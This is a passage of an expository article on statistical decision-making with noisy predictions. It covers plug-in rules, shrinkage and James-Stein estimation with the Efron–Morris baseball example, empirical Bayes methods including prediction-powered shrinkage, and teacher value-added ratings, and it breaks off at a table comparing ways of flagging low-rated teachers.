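# Acting on Noisy Predictions About People: Plug-in Rules, Shrinkage and Empirical Bayes

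## How a noisy prediction can be worse than none

Public agencies regularly have to treat people according to something they cannot observe, so they predict it. A government that pays cash to poor households in a country where most work is informal does not know what those households earn, so it predicts their consumption from their housing, schooling and assets. This method, called a proxy means test, underlies antipoverty programs in Colombia, Pakistan and Mexico, as Yamin notes in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025). Similarly, school districts use test scores to estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' learning, and clinics compute each patient's risk of a heart attack.

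Every such prediction contains some error, which agencies usually ignore. An agency that follows the plug-in rule treats each prediction as the true value and takes the action that would be best if it were. Yamin describes this as the usual practice in poverty targeting, and Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, find it throughout applied work on economic policy.

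The plug-in rule can do worse than throwing the predictions away. One small made-up population is enough to show why.

### True values, signals and rules

Each person has a true value θ, such as their income, teaching skill, or benefit from a program. The decision maker sees only a signal X, which equals θ plus random noise. The noise averages zero, and its typical size is the standard error, σ. Statisticians call the distribution of true values across the population the prior and write it as G. The posterior mean is the average true value among people who share a given signal and a given standard error.

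A loss function scores each action against the truth, and higher scores are worse. A rule's risk is its expected loss over the randomness in the data. Risk can be calculated for one person with a fixed θ or averaged over the whole population. The figures below are population averages unless a particular θ is specified.

The perfect-information rule is the best rule for someone who knows every θ, so nobody can follow it in practice. The oracle Bayes rule is the best rule for someone who knows G but sees only the noisy signal X for each person. Nobody knows G exactly either, but an agency with signals for many people can come close to the oracle rule by estimating G from all of them and using the estimate in place of G. This is the empirical Bayes rule. No-data rules ignore individual signals, such as paying nobody, treating everyone alike or choosing at random.

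Regret is how much worse a rule does than a benchmark, which needs to be stated because "oracle" can mean two different benchmarks. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of decision theory for policy choice, defines regret against an oracle who knows the true welfare of every policy. Yamin measures it against an oracle who knows only the distribution of incomes. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (Petrou-Zeniou, 2026) distinguishes them by calling the first a "fully-informed oracle". The gap between how well the two oracles do is the loss from noise that no rule can avoid with the existing data. Any further shortfall below the oracle Bayes rule comes from using the data badly or from not knowing G.

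### Guessing a number

Suppose θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ = 2, so the noise has twice the standard deviation of θ. The task is to estimate each person's θ with a number a, and the loss is the squared error, (a − θ)².

The plug-in rule uses X as its estimate of θ. Its error is the noise, so its risk is σ² = 4. A rule that ignores the data and predicts the population mean, 0, for everyone is off by θ, so its risk is the variance of the true values, which is 1, a quarter of the plug-in rule's risk.

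The plug-in rule has risk σ², the variance of the noise, while guessing the mean has risk σθ², the variance of the true values. The plug-in rule therefore does worse whenever σ² exceeds σθ², whether or not the distributions are normal.

There is a lot of room between believing the signal and ignoring it. Suppose the decision maker reports cX, for some fraction c. The error is then c times the noise, minus (1 − c) times θ. Noise and true value are independent, so their contributions to the average squared error simply add:

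risk = c²σ² + (1 − c)²σθ²

Setting c = 1 gives the plug-in rule and c = 0 gives the mean. The minimum lies at c = σθ²/(σθ² + σ²), which here is 1/5, and the risk there is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. Moving an estimate toward a common value in this way is shrinkage. When the population mean is some μ other than zero, the same calculation gives

posterior mean = λX + (1 − λ)μ, with λ = σθ²/(σθ² + σ²)

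Hull and Kolesár's review *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) centers on this formula. If both θ and the noise are normal, the formula gives exactly the posterior mean, and no other function of X has lower average squared error. Without normality, it is still the best rule among those linear in X. Its risk is λσ², which is always below both σ² and σθ². Even a very noisy signal is therefore useful to someone who discounts it properly. Here the risk is 20% lower than that of guessing the mean, whereas perfect information would reduce it to zero.

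Shrinkage does better on average but gives some people worse estimates. For a person with a fixed true value θ, the plug-in rule has risk 4 whatever θ is, while X/5 has risk 0.16 + 0.64θ². Shrinkage therefore has the higher risk when θ is more than √6, about 2.45, from the mean, which is true of only about 1.4% of this population. Hull and Kolesár derive the same boundary in general form, and conclude that shrinkage suits an agency that cares about average performance over many similar decisions, but not one that must protect each individual estimate. The James-Stein estimator lowers average risk for any fixed set of true values, without assuming a prior.

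### Selecting people at a cost

Agencies usually use predictions to make decisions. Suppose the agency can enroll people in a program at a cost of 1 each, and that enrolling someone produces a benefit of θ. The payoff is θ − 1 for each person selected and 0 for everyone else, and the loss is the negative of the payoff.

Under the plug-in rule, the agency enrolls everyone with X above 1. The predicted gain from enrolling a person with X = 2 is 1, but the average true value of people with X = 2 is 2/5, so the agency loses an average of 0.6 on each one.

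To get the total, note that X has variance 1 + 4 = 5. The average θ at a given X is X/5, so selecting everyone above a cutoff t yields the average of X/5 − 1 over the people above t, counting zero for the rest. For a normal distribution that comes to

payoff per person = φ(t/√5)/√5 − [1 − Φ(t/√5)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of it lying to the left of a point. The first term is the benefit, spread over the whole population, and the bracket is the share selected, which is also the cost. With t = 1, the benefit is 0.361/2.236 = 0.161 and the cost is 0.327, for a payoff of −0.166. The oracle Bayes rule selects when X/5 exceeds 1, so t = 5, and the payoff is 0.0146 − 0.0127, or about +0.002. With perfect information the agency selects when θ itself exceeds 1, and gets φ(1) − [1 − Φ(1)] = 0.242 − 0.159 = +0.083.

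| Rule | Share selected | Average true value of those selected | Payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (X above 1) | 32.7% | 0.49 | −0.166 |
| No-data: select nobody | 0% | n/a | 0 |
| No-data: select everybody | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| Oracle Bayes (X/5 above 1) | 1.3% | 1.16 | +0.002 |
| Perfect information (θ above 1) | 15.9% | 1.53 | +0.083 |

The plug-in rule enrolls about twice as many people as it should even with perfect information, and wastes half the money. It would also look like a success to anyone who judged it by its own predictions, because these overstate the benefit for the people selected (the winner's curse). Those people have an average X of 2.47, which suggests a gain of 0.48 per head of population, but the true result is a loss of 0.166.

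Signals this poor are nearly worthless for this decision, even for the oracle Bayes rule. An agency that selected nobody would have a regret of only 0.002 against that rule, compared with 0.168 for the plug-in rule. Against perfect information, the regret is 0.083 for selecting nobody and 0.249 for the plug-in rule.

The break-even point is also lower in the selection problem. When the task was guessing numbers, the plug-in rule did worse than guessing the mean once σ passed 1. In the selection problem, with the same population, it does worse than selecting nobody once σ passes about 0.88. The level of noise at which predictions stop being safe to act on therefore depends on the decision.

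Doctors meet the same problem when they treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. If the score overestimates risk, the actual event rate among the treated patients can be below the threshold, and treating nobody would then have been better, as *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains. The same thing happens in the table, where people who cost 1 to enroll are worth 0.49. If the score underestimates risk, using it can be worse than treating everybody. Medical researchers have called a score "clinically harmful" when its errors make it worse than both uniform policies, but Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, find that definition too lenient, because a flawed score can beat both policies and still miss a large benefit. They are right, and the same applies well beyond medicine. Beating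 a no-data rule is a minimum standard, and comparison with the oracle Bayes rule shows how much more the same data could deliver.

The damage can be far larger when the size of the action depends on the signal. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a policy maker who wants to move an outcome by 1 using an instrument whose effect per unit is θ. The right setting is 1/θ. The plug-in rule replaces θ with a noisy estimate X, so its setting, 1/X, is enormous when X is near zero. The expected squared error in the outcome is infinite for every nonzero θ, however small the standard error σ. When θ equals one standard error, the plug-in action has a 30.9% chance of being worse than doing nothing. The researchers prefer a "cautious" rule that sets the instrument to X/(X² + σ²), which stays close to 1/X when the signal is strong and never exceeds 1/(2σ) in size.

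In that problem, the cautious rule's expected loss is never higher than that of the plug-in rule or of doing nothing, and is sometimes lower than each, so statisticians call both alternatives inadmissible. This result holds only when there is a single target outcome. With two or more, doing nothing gives the best worst-case guarantee of any rule, because the instrument might help one outcome only by hurting another. The cautious rule's worst-case risk is then slightly higher, by at most 10.4% with one instrument, but its risk is much lower in most other cases.

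### What noise leaves alone

Suppose instead that the agency has exactly enough places for a tenth of the population and takes the people with the highest X. It would choose the same people if it used X/5, because dividing every signal by five doesn't change their order. When everyone has the same standard error and the same prior, shrinkage changes thresholds and amounts but not the ranking.

The plug-in rule and the oracle Bayes rule therefore select the same people here, with an average true value of 0.78, compared with 0 for a random draw and 1.75 under perfect information. The earlier losses came from letting X determine how many people to enroll. The plug-in rule is much less risky for an agency with a fixed number of places and equally noisy signals.

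Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove that when standard errors are equal, ranking people by posterior mean or by the probability of belonging in the top group gives the same list. That list can still be poor. When the noise variance equals the variance of true values, about 53% of those picked for the top tenth do not belong there, even if the selection rule is an oracle that knows the distribution of true values.

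When standard errors differ, a person with a lower score can have a higher posterior mean and so be the better choice. Under the same prior, a person with X = 3 and σ = 2 has a posterior mean of 3/5 = 0.6. For a person with X = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, λ is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the posterior mean is 1.2.

How often this matters depends on how much the standard errors vary. Hull and Kolesár picked the top and bottom quarters of 172 school-grades (one grade in one elementary school) in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, first by raw estimates and then by shrunken ones. Three school-grades entered the selected groups and three left. Most of the standard errors were between 0.04 and 0.07, so shrinkage changed the ranking little. Where standard errors vary more, the agency must choose between high, noisy estimates and lower, more precise ones. The choice is harder under precision dependence, when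 noisily measured units also tend to have higher or lower true values. The agency also needs to specify its goal, because Gu and Koenker show that with unequal standard errors, the people with the highest posterior means may not be the people most likely to belong at the top.

### Predictions that are already shrunk

A prediction does not need shrinking if it is already calibrated, meaning that people who receive the same prediction P have an average true value of P. The signal X is unbiased, meaning that people with the same true value θ have an average X of θ, but it is not calibrated. In the example, people with X = 5 have an average true value of only 1. The prediction P = X/5 is calibrated but biased, since people whose true value is 1 receive an average prediction of 0.2. True values have a variance of 1, X has a variance of 5, and P has a variance of 0.2.

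A calibrated prediction is already the posterior mean of the outcome given that prediction, so an agency can act on it at face value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, for any decision about a yes-or-no outcome, no other way of turning calibrated predictions into actions has a higher expected payoff than treating them as correct. Ignoring the predictions is one of those other ways, so acting on perfectly calibrated predictions at face value cannot do worse on average than a no-data rule. The plug-in rule fails when an agency treats an unbiased signal, or a badly calibrated one, as though it were calibrated.

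However, a calibrated prediction is not necessarily useful. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out that calibration is a weaker property than being the best possible prediction, and that even predicting the population average for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

Shrinking a calibrated prediction a second time makes it worse. Dividing P by five again gives X/25, which raises the risk from 0.8 to about 0.93.

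For outcomes that are not yes-or-no, acting on P at face value is safe only when the decision depends on the mean alone. It does under squared error and in the enrollment problem, where the benefit is θ. It does not for an agency looking for people with θ above 2. Two people may both have a posterior mean of 1, but if the agency knows one person's θ almost exactly and the other's hardly at all, only the second person's θ has much chance of being above 2.

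Machine-learning predictions usually lie somewhere between X and P. Most methods use regularization, which makes predictions less extreme, and developers choose how much to apply by checking average squared error on data the model has not seen. Hull and Kolesár point out that this is shrinkage under another name. But because the amount is chosen to reduce average error, a person with unusual traits may still get a very noisy prediction if the training data include few similar people. The population may also have changed since the training data were collected.

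Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, model the in-between case for wealth predicted from satellite images. Apart from a constant, their prediction equals kθ plus noise, with k between 0 and 1. An unbiased signal has k = 1. In the worked example, calibration at a given k requires a noise variance of exactly k(1 − k). X/5 meets this condition, with k = 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.16. X/2, the output of a model that shrinks but not enough, has k = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, when calibration would need 0.25. Its risk is 1.25, which is still higher than the risk of guessing the mean.

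The satellite predictions vary less than true wealth, overstating the wealth of poor places and understating that of rich ones. A perfectly calibrated prediction does the same, so this pattern is not proof of a defect, though people tend to read it as one. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) shows that, given the true outcome, ordinary regression predictions shrink toward the mean by a factor equal to R², the share of variance that the regression explains (1/5 in the example). Lee and Chen propose a regression that removes this shrinkage, and confusingly call the result "outcome-calibrated". Their correction is useful for measuring how strongly an outcome is associated with other things, which shrunken predictions understate. But it is the wrong correction for decisions about individuals, and in the example it would turn X/5 back into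 X.

Whether a proxy means test's predictions already look shrunk depends on what counts as the true value. Yamin takes θ to be the average income of households with the same observable traits. The prediction is an unbiased estimate of that average, but it is noisy because the survey behind it is finite, so it needs shrinking. Compared with each household's own income, the same prediction may already look pulled toward the middle. Under squared error, a household's departure from its group average adds the same amount to every rule's risk, so it cannot affect which rule is best.

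The agency can test its predictions by taking fresh data with known true values and regressing those values on the predictions. The slope is 0.2 for X, 0.4 for X/2 and 1 for X/5. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out and need more shrinkage, while a slope above 1 means they have been shrunk too much. Even when the slope is 1 across the whole population, the predictions can be badly off for some groups, which matters if the agency's decisions depend on those groups.

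## Eighteen baseball players and James-Stein shrinkage

The best amount of shrinkage in the made-up population depended on the variance of the true values, which an agency does not know. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that calculates the amount from the noisy signals. For three or more quantities, the rule has a lower total squared error on average than the plug-in rule, whatever the true values are.

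In the best-known demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used 45 turns at bat by each of 18 major league players early in the 1970 season to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that produce a hit. The players each had between 70 and 586 turns still to come, so the later average can stand in for the true value.

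Statisticians at the time doubted that shrinkage was worth using. John Tukey, one of the most prominent, had said in 1972 that it would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris made their test harder by including Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, but they acknowledged choosing examples in which they expected the method to do well.

### Shrinking the batting averages

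James and Stein's rule needs every signal to have the same standard error, and batting averages do not quite meet that condition. After 45 turns the standard error is about .065 for a true .250 hitter and .073 for a .400 hitter. Efron and Morris therefore converted each early average y to

X = √45 × arcsin(2y − 1)

which has a standard error within 0.036 of 1 for any true average between .150 and .850. Clemente's .400 becomes −1.35, and the mean of all 18 converted averages, X̄, is −3.275. They then moved every player toward that mean:

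estimate = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V)(X − X̄)

Here k is the number of players and V is the sum of the squared distances from X̄. With k = 18, (k − 3)/V is 0.791, so each player's estimate keeps 20.9% of its distance from the mean. Clemente's estimate moves from −1.35 to −2.87, which in batting averages is a drop from .400 to about .290.

| Player | First 45 turns | James-Stein estimate | Rest of season |
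|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the converted scale, the plug-in rule has a total squared error of 17.56 and the James-Stein rule 5.01. The shrunken estimate has the smaller error for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez.

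Most of that gain is available without any individual data. Predicting X̄ for every player gives a total error of 5.66, and the James-Stein rule improves on this by only about 12%. No other rule that shrinks every player in the same proportion could have done much better. With hindsight, the best fraction to keep was 18.7%, which gives an error of 5.00.

The no-data rule does much worse in another of Efron and Morris's examples. They simulated a statistical test 500 times at each of 17 sample sizes to estimate how often it wrongly rejects a true hypothesis, then computed the exact rates. The simulated rates had a total error of 18.9. The no-data rule, which used the textbook value of 5% for every sample size, had an error of 23.4. Stein's rule, which shrank the simulated rates about a third of the way toward 5%, had an error of 10.2. Someone choosing between the data and the no-data rule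 would have needed to know which was more accurate for the problem at hand.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are k people with fixed true values θ₁ to θₖ, and each signal Xᵢ is normal with mean θᵢ and variance 1, independently of the others. The plug-in rule has a total risk of k. The simplest James-Stein estimator shrinks toward zero:

estimate of θᵢ = (1 − (k − 2)/S) Xᵢ, where S is the sum of all the Xᵢ²

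If k is at least 3, the James-Stein estimator's total risk is below k for every set of true values. When the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, (k − 2)σ² replaces k − 2. Morris and Lysy (2012) note in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* that the target can be any constant, not just zero, and can differ from person to person. The version used for the baseball players estimates its target from the same data, which is why it has k − 3 in place of k − 2 and needs at least four people.

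The result seemed implausible because the estimate for one person depends on signals about other people, who may have nothing to do with that person. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, recalls that the shocking part was the word "always", because two centuries of statistical practice had relied on the unshrunken estimates. One reason to expect some gain from shrinkage is that noise spreads the signals out. On average, the sum of the squared signals exceeds the sum of the squared true values by k.

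The proof needs one fact about the normal distribution, known as Stein's lemma. If X is normal with mean θ and variance 1, then for any smooth function g whose slope g′ has a finite average,

E[(X − θ) g(X)] = E[g′(X)]

where E is the average over the noise. The left side is the integral of g(x) multiplied by (x − θ)φ(x − θ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The slope of φ(x − θ) is −(x − θ)φ(x − θ), so integration by parts moves the derivative onto g and gives the right side. This replaces an expression that contains the unknown θ with one that an analyst can compute from X.

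If we estimate θᵢ by Xᵢ − bXᵢ/S, for some constant b, the error is (Xᵢ − θᵢ) − bXᵢ/S. Squaring this error and summing over all k people gives three terms.

1. The sum of (Xᵢ − θᵢ)² is the plug-in rule's error, which averages k.
2. The cross term is −2b times the sum of (Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/S. Apply Stein's lemma to one person at a time, holding the other signals fixed. The slope of Xᵢ/S with respect to Xᵢ is 1/S − 2Xᵢ²/S². Added over all k people, the slopes come to k/S − 2/S, so the cross term averages −2b(k − 2)E[1/S].
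3. The sum of b²Xᵢ²/S² is b²/S, which averages b²E[1/S].

Adding these up,

total risk = k − [2b(k − 2) − b²] E[1/S]

The bracket is positive for any b between 0 and 2(k − 2), and is largest at b = k − 2, the value in James and Stein's rule. The total risk is then k − (k − 2)²E[1/S]. Because S is a sum of squares, E[1/S] is positive whatever the true values are, so the total risk is always below k. The proof does not require the θᵢ to come from a prior or resemble one another. It fails for one or two people, because the bracket is then negative for every positive b and E[1/S] is infinite.

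The gain is guaranteed but may be tiny. If every true value equals the target, the total risk falls from k to 2. If the true values lie far from the target, S is huge and the rule shrinks very little. For shrinkage toward the mean, Efron and Morris give an upper limit on the total risk of k − (k − 3)²/(k − 3 + D), where D is the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their own mean. Treating the rest-of-season averages as the true values gives D = 5.7 and a limit of 7.1, compared with 18 for the plug-in rule.

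When S is smaller than k − 2, the basic James-Stein rule's multiplier is negative, so people with signals above the target get estimates below it. The positive-part version replaces a negative multiplier with zero, which gives everyone the target value. This lowers the total risk further for every set of true values, so the basic rule is itself inadmissible.

### Estimating the error without knowing the truth

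The proof also provides a way to estimate a rule's risk from the data alone. Removing the average from the risk formula leaves k − (k − 2)²/S, which contains only observed quantities and whose average is exactly the rule's total risk. This is a case of Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. For the baseball players, the corresponding estimate is 18 − 15²/V, or about 6.1, using only data available in early May. The actual error turned out to be 5.0.

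For a single signal with variance σ² and any smooth rule h, the general formula is

SURE = (h(X) − X)² + 2σ²h′(X) − σ²

The first term measures how far the rule moves the signal, and the second how strongly the estimate still responds to it. An analyst can sum the expression over everyone for each of many candidate rules and adopt the rule with the lowest total. For rules that shrink every signal by the same proportion toward a fixed target, this gives almost exactly the James-Stein rule, with b = k instead of k − 2. ASSURE, a more recent method, adapts the idea to deciding whom to select.

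### The empirical Bayes reading

Efron and Morris offer a more intuitive account of the factor (k − 2)/S. If the true values come from a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², the oracle Bayes rule removes a share 1 − λ = 1/(1 + τ²) of each signal. Someone who doesn't know τ² can estimate this share from the spread of the signals, because their variance is 1 + τ² and (k − 2)/S averages exactly 1/(1 + τ²). The James-Stein rule is therefore the posterior mean with (k − 2)/S in place of the unknown share.

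For the baseball players, the estimated share is 0.791, almost the same as the 0.8 in the made-up population. This implies that true ability varied with a standard deviation of 0.51, about half that of the noise. The rest-of-season averages had a standard deviation of 0.56, which includes some noise.

If 0.791 is the correct share, the oracle Bayes rule has a risk of 0.21 per player, against 1 for the plug-in rule. Because the prior is unknown, the James-Stein rule estimates both the mean and the share, which adds 3 × 0.791/18, or about 0.13, to the risk per player. This increase is its regret against the oracle Bayes rule, and with 1,000 players it would be about 0.002. An agency with signals for thousands of people therefore loses very little by estimating a normal prior, provided the true prior is normal.

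Efron points out that the "always" no longer applies under the empirical Bayes reading, because its guarantee holds on average over a prior. But this reading is more flexible, since the same reasoning works with other priors, including nonparametric ones that the analyst estimates without assuming a shape.

### The Clemente problem

The theorem covers total error, so one person's estimate can get much worse if the others improve enough. Clemente's loss was small. On the converted scale, shrinkage moved his estimate from 0.75 above his later average to 0.77 below it. Efron and Morris warn that one person's risk can reach about k/4 times its plug-in value. For 18 players, the worst case is 4.60, compared with 1 for the plug-in rule.

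This worst case arises when one person is roughly four standard errors from a group of similar people. Because the others are so alike, the rule shrinks every estimate by the same large proportion, which moves the exceptional person's estimate a long way. The error would be smaller for an even more extreme person, because their signal would inflate S and the rule would barely shrink anyone.

Efron and Morris had proposed a remedy in 1972 called limited translation. It follows the James-Stein rule but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the raw signal. In the baseball example, one version caps the move at 0.68 standard errors, whereas the James-Stein rule had moved Clemente's estimate by about 1.5. The cap reduces the worst individual risk from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the expected reduction in total error. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, very close to the .346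 he went on to hit.

The cap made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse. He began the season at .178 and then hit .316, so more shrinkage improved his prediction. His error was 2.17 standard errors under the plug-in rule, 1.49 with the cap and 1.08 under the James-Stein rule without it. The capped rule's total error was about 5.8, slightly worse than predicting the mean for everyone. A looser cap, designed to keep 90% of the savings, reduced the total to about 4.5. Eighteen players in one season are too few to show which cap is best, and the stronger argument for having one is the guarantee it gives each individual.

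Another remedy is to replace the normal prior, because it shrinks everyone in the same proportion. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes priors with heavier tails, which shrink small signals almost to zero and leave very large ones nearly unchanged. The choice of prior can greatly change the estimates. Efron compares the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy men, with a standard error of 1 for each gene. For a signal of 4, the James-Stein estimate is 0.90 and a more flexible empirical Bayes estimate is 2.56.

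Baseball fans already knew that Clemente had been an exceptional hitter for years, but neither remedy uses that information. It would have been better to shrink his estimate toward a prediction for a player with his record than toward the average of the 18 players.

### Unequal standard errors

In most administrative data, some units are measured much more precisely than others. Efron and Morris faced this problem when estimating infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They measured each city's rate relative to what its age structure would predict, then applied the posterior-mean formula with the city's own standard error, a mean of zero, and a variance of true values, A, estimated from all 36 cities. The highest raw rate, 29.3% above expectation with a standard error of 30.4 points, shrank to 3.5%. The second highest, 21.4% with a standard error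 of only 3.9 points, shrank to 19.2% and so ranked above the first.

The James-Stein guarantee does not carry over to this rule. If one unit is so noisy that it accounts for nearly all of the total error, the problem effectively has only one dimension, where no rule can beat the raw estimate for every true value. An analyst can restore the guarantee by dividing each signal by its standard error, but it then applies only to errors measured in standard errors, and the rule shrinks all signals by the same proportion instead of shrinking the imprecise ones more.

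The remaining guarantee depends on A. Efron and Morris found that the raw rates had roughly two to seven times the risk of the shrunken ones over the range of A that the data made plausible. The raw rates would have been better only if A exceeded 0.065, about five times its estimated value. The formula can also give poor estimates when the true rates are related to how precisely they are measured.

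### A machine-learning prediction as the target

Since the theorem allows a different target for each person, the target can be a prediction from that person's characteristics. The prediction must not depend on the noise in the signal it will correct. A model trained on the same signals would partly reproduce their noise, and shrinking toward its predictions would remove too little of that noise.

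Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, avoid this by splitting the data. The procedure for equal standard errors is as follows.

1. Divide the units into two halves.
2. In the first half, train any machine-learning model to predict the noisy signals from the units' characteristics.
3. Apply the model to the second half, average the squared gaps between signals and predictions, and subtract σ². Call the result A, or zero if it is negative.
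4. Move each signal in the second half a fraction σ²/(σ² + A) of the way to its prediction.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

A poor model produces large gaps and so a large A, which gives its predictions little weight. With normal noise and at least five units in each half, Ignatiadis and Wager prove that the total risk is below that of the raw signals for any set of true values, however bad the model is. The minimum of five follows from the proof of the James-Stein theorem, because their fraction corresponds to b = k, which is below the limit of 2(k − 2) only when k is at least 5. With unequal standard errors, they choose A by minimizing SURE, and the guarantee becomes approximate but improves as the number of units grows.

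They tested the method on nonviolent crime rates in 2,118 American communities, using a sample equivalent to 200 residents from each and measuring error against the full records. The raw rates from the samples had a mean squared error of 223.9, in the study's units. Predictions from XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did worse, at 398.0. Shrinking the raw rates toward their overall mean lowered the error to 184.2. Shrinking them toward the XGBoost predictions lowered it to 152.0, 32% below the error of the raw rates, even though the predictions were less accurate than the raw rates when used alone. With 500 residents per community, the raw rates were more reliable, and shrinking them toward the predictions reduced the error by only 15%.

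Shrinking estimates toward a common target can move some of them in the wrong direction. Ignatiadis and Wager estimated films' average ratings from a tenth of the users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and checked the estimates against the other users' ratings. Films that were both horror and science fiction tended to score below average. When these films had few ratings, shrinking their estimates toward the overall mean generally raised them. Shrinking toward a prediction based on genre and year instead lowered them, which was usually correct.

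In that work, the model predicts one value per unit. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, consider units that each contain many items, only a few of which people have labeled. For example, an analyst might want to estimate a product's average star rating with a model's predictions for every review but the actual stars for only a fifth of them. Their method, PAS, uses the model's predictions twice.

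1. For each product, compute the average true label, the model's average prediction on the labeled reviews, and its average prediction on the unlabeled ones.
2. Add to the average label a fraction r of the difference between the unlabeled and labeled prediction averages. This corrects for having happened to label unusually good or bad reviews. The result is unbiased for any fixed r, and the method picks the r that minimizes its variance, v. Li and Ignatiadis call this step power tuning.
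3. Shrink the tuned estimate toward the model's average prediction on the unlabeled reviews, giving the tuned estimate a weight w = ω/(ω + v). Products with noisier estimates move further.
4. Choose the single number ω, shared by all products, that minimizes an estimate of the total risk.

Ordinary SURE would give the wrong answer in the last step, because the tuned estimate and its target both depend on the unlabeled predictions. Li and Ignatiadis derive a version that allows for the covariance c between them. For each product it is

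(2w − 1)v + 2(1 − w)c + (1 − w)²(tuned estimate − target)²

With c = 0 this is SURE for linear shrinkage. It doesn't require normal noise. As the number of products grows, PAS provably does at least as well on average as both the tuned estimates and the model's predictions.

They tested PAS on 200 food products sold by Amazon and on 122 groups of galaxies, where the task was to estimate the share with spiral arms. For the reviews they used BERT, a language model from 2018, both in its general form and after further training on reviews of other products. In each of 200 random splits, they kept the labels for 20% of the items. The February 2025 version of the paper gives these mean squared errors, in thousandths:

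| Method | Reviews, general BERT | Reviews, further-trained BERT | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Predictions alone | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Power-tuned estimates | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Power-tuned, shrunk toward their overall mean | 9.3 | 6.3 | 0.98 |
| PAS | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

PAS reduces the error by 65%, 86% and 57% relative to using the labels alone. Much of this reduction comes from power tuning. The shrinkage step reduces the error by a further 20%, 48% and 13%, and helps most when the model is accurate. Acting on the predictions alone would have worked well with the further-trained model but poorly in the other two cases. PAS had the lowest error in all three cases without needing the type of case as an input.

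PAS still has the Clemente problem. Its estimates were closer to the truth than those from the labels alone for 71%, 81% and 67% of the individual products or galaxy groups, and worse for the rest. Shrinkage also makes it harder to judge how uncertain any one estimate is. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) cautions that shrinkage of this kind may invalidate conclusions about a single task even as it lowers the total error. Morris had earlier derived intervals for shrunken estimates in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*. In his application they were 37% shorter than the usual ones and contained the true values more often than their stated rate. For PAS, Li and Ignatiadis suggest developing intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate on average across all the units, though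 these could still miss more often for an exceptional unit.

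## Rating teachers and estimating the whole distribution

James-Stein shrinkage uses only the prior's mean and variance. These fully describe a normal prior, but true values may instead bunch together at one end or trail off at the other. Teacher ratings show how much the shape of the prior matters. School systems have data on thousands of teachers, enough to estimate the shape, and the best-known proposal for using the ratings concerns only the lowest-rated 5%.

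### From test scores to a rating

A teacher's value-added is how much higher the teacher's pupils score than they would have with an average teacher, measured in standard deviations of pupils' test scores. Gilraine, Gu and McMillan describe the usual calculation in *A Nonparametric Approach for Studying Teacher Impacts* (2022).

1. Predict each pupil's score from earlier scores, family background and other characteristics, including the teacher's experience.
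2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.
3. Average the differences over all the pupils the teacher has taught.

This average is the signal X. It equals the teacher's true value-added, θ, plus noise, if the assignment of similar pupils to teachers is as good as random. Economists still argue about whether this condition holds. If it does not, the average is biased, and shrinkage corrects only for noise.

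The noise comes from everything besides the teacher that makes a pupil do better or worse than predicted, and it averages out slowly. In North Carolina its variance is 0.248 per pupil, so the estimate for a teacher with n pupils has a standard error of √(0.248/n). That is 0.18 for 8 pupils, 0.11 for 20 and 0.06 for 60. Under a normal prior, true value-added has a standard deviation of 0.22 across teachers, so the standard error for a class of 8 is nearly as large as the spread between teachers.

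Thirty-nine American states required teacher evaluations to include value-added measures by the end of 2017. Districts decide on tenure early, after two years in California and three in Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, when they still have few pupils' test scores for each teacher. In 2009 the economist Eric Hanushek proposed dismissing the lowest-rated 5% of teachers and replacing them with average ones, and researchers have studied the idea since.

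### Who lands in the bottom 5%

Suppose half of a state's teachers have each taught 8 pupils and the other half have each taught 60. Both halves have the same normal distribution of true values, with North Carolina's standard deviation. The state wants to flag 5% of its teachers and can rank them by raw average, by posterior mean, or by the posterior probability that their true value is in the bottom 5%.

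| Ranking | Flagged, of those with 8 pupils | Flagged, of those with 60 pupils | Average gain from replacing a flagged teacher | Flagged teachers not truly in the bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 6.8% | 3.2% | 0.371 | 43% |
| Posterior mean | 3.2% | 6.8% | 0.394 | 39% |
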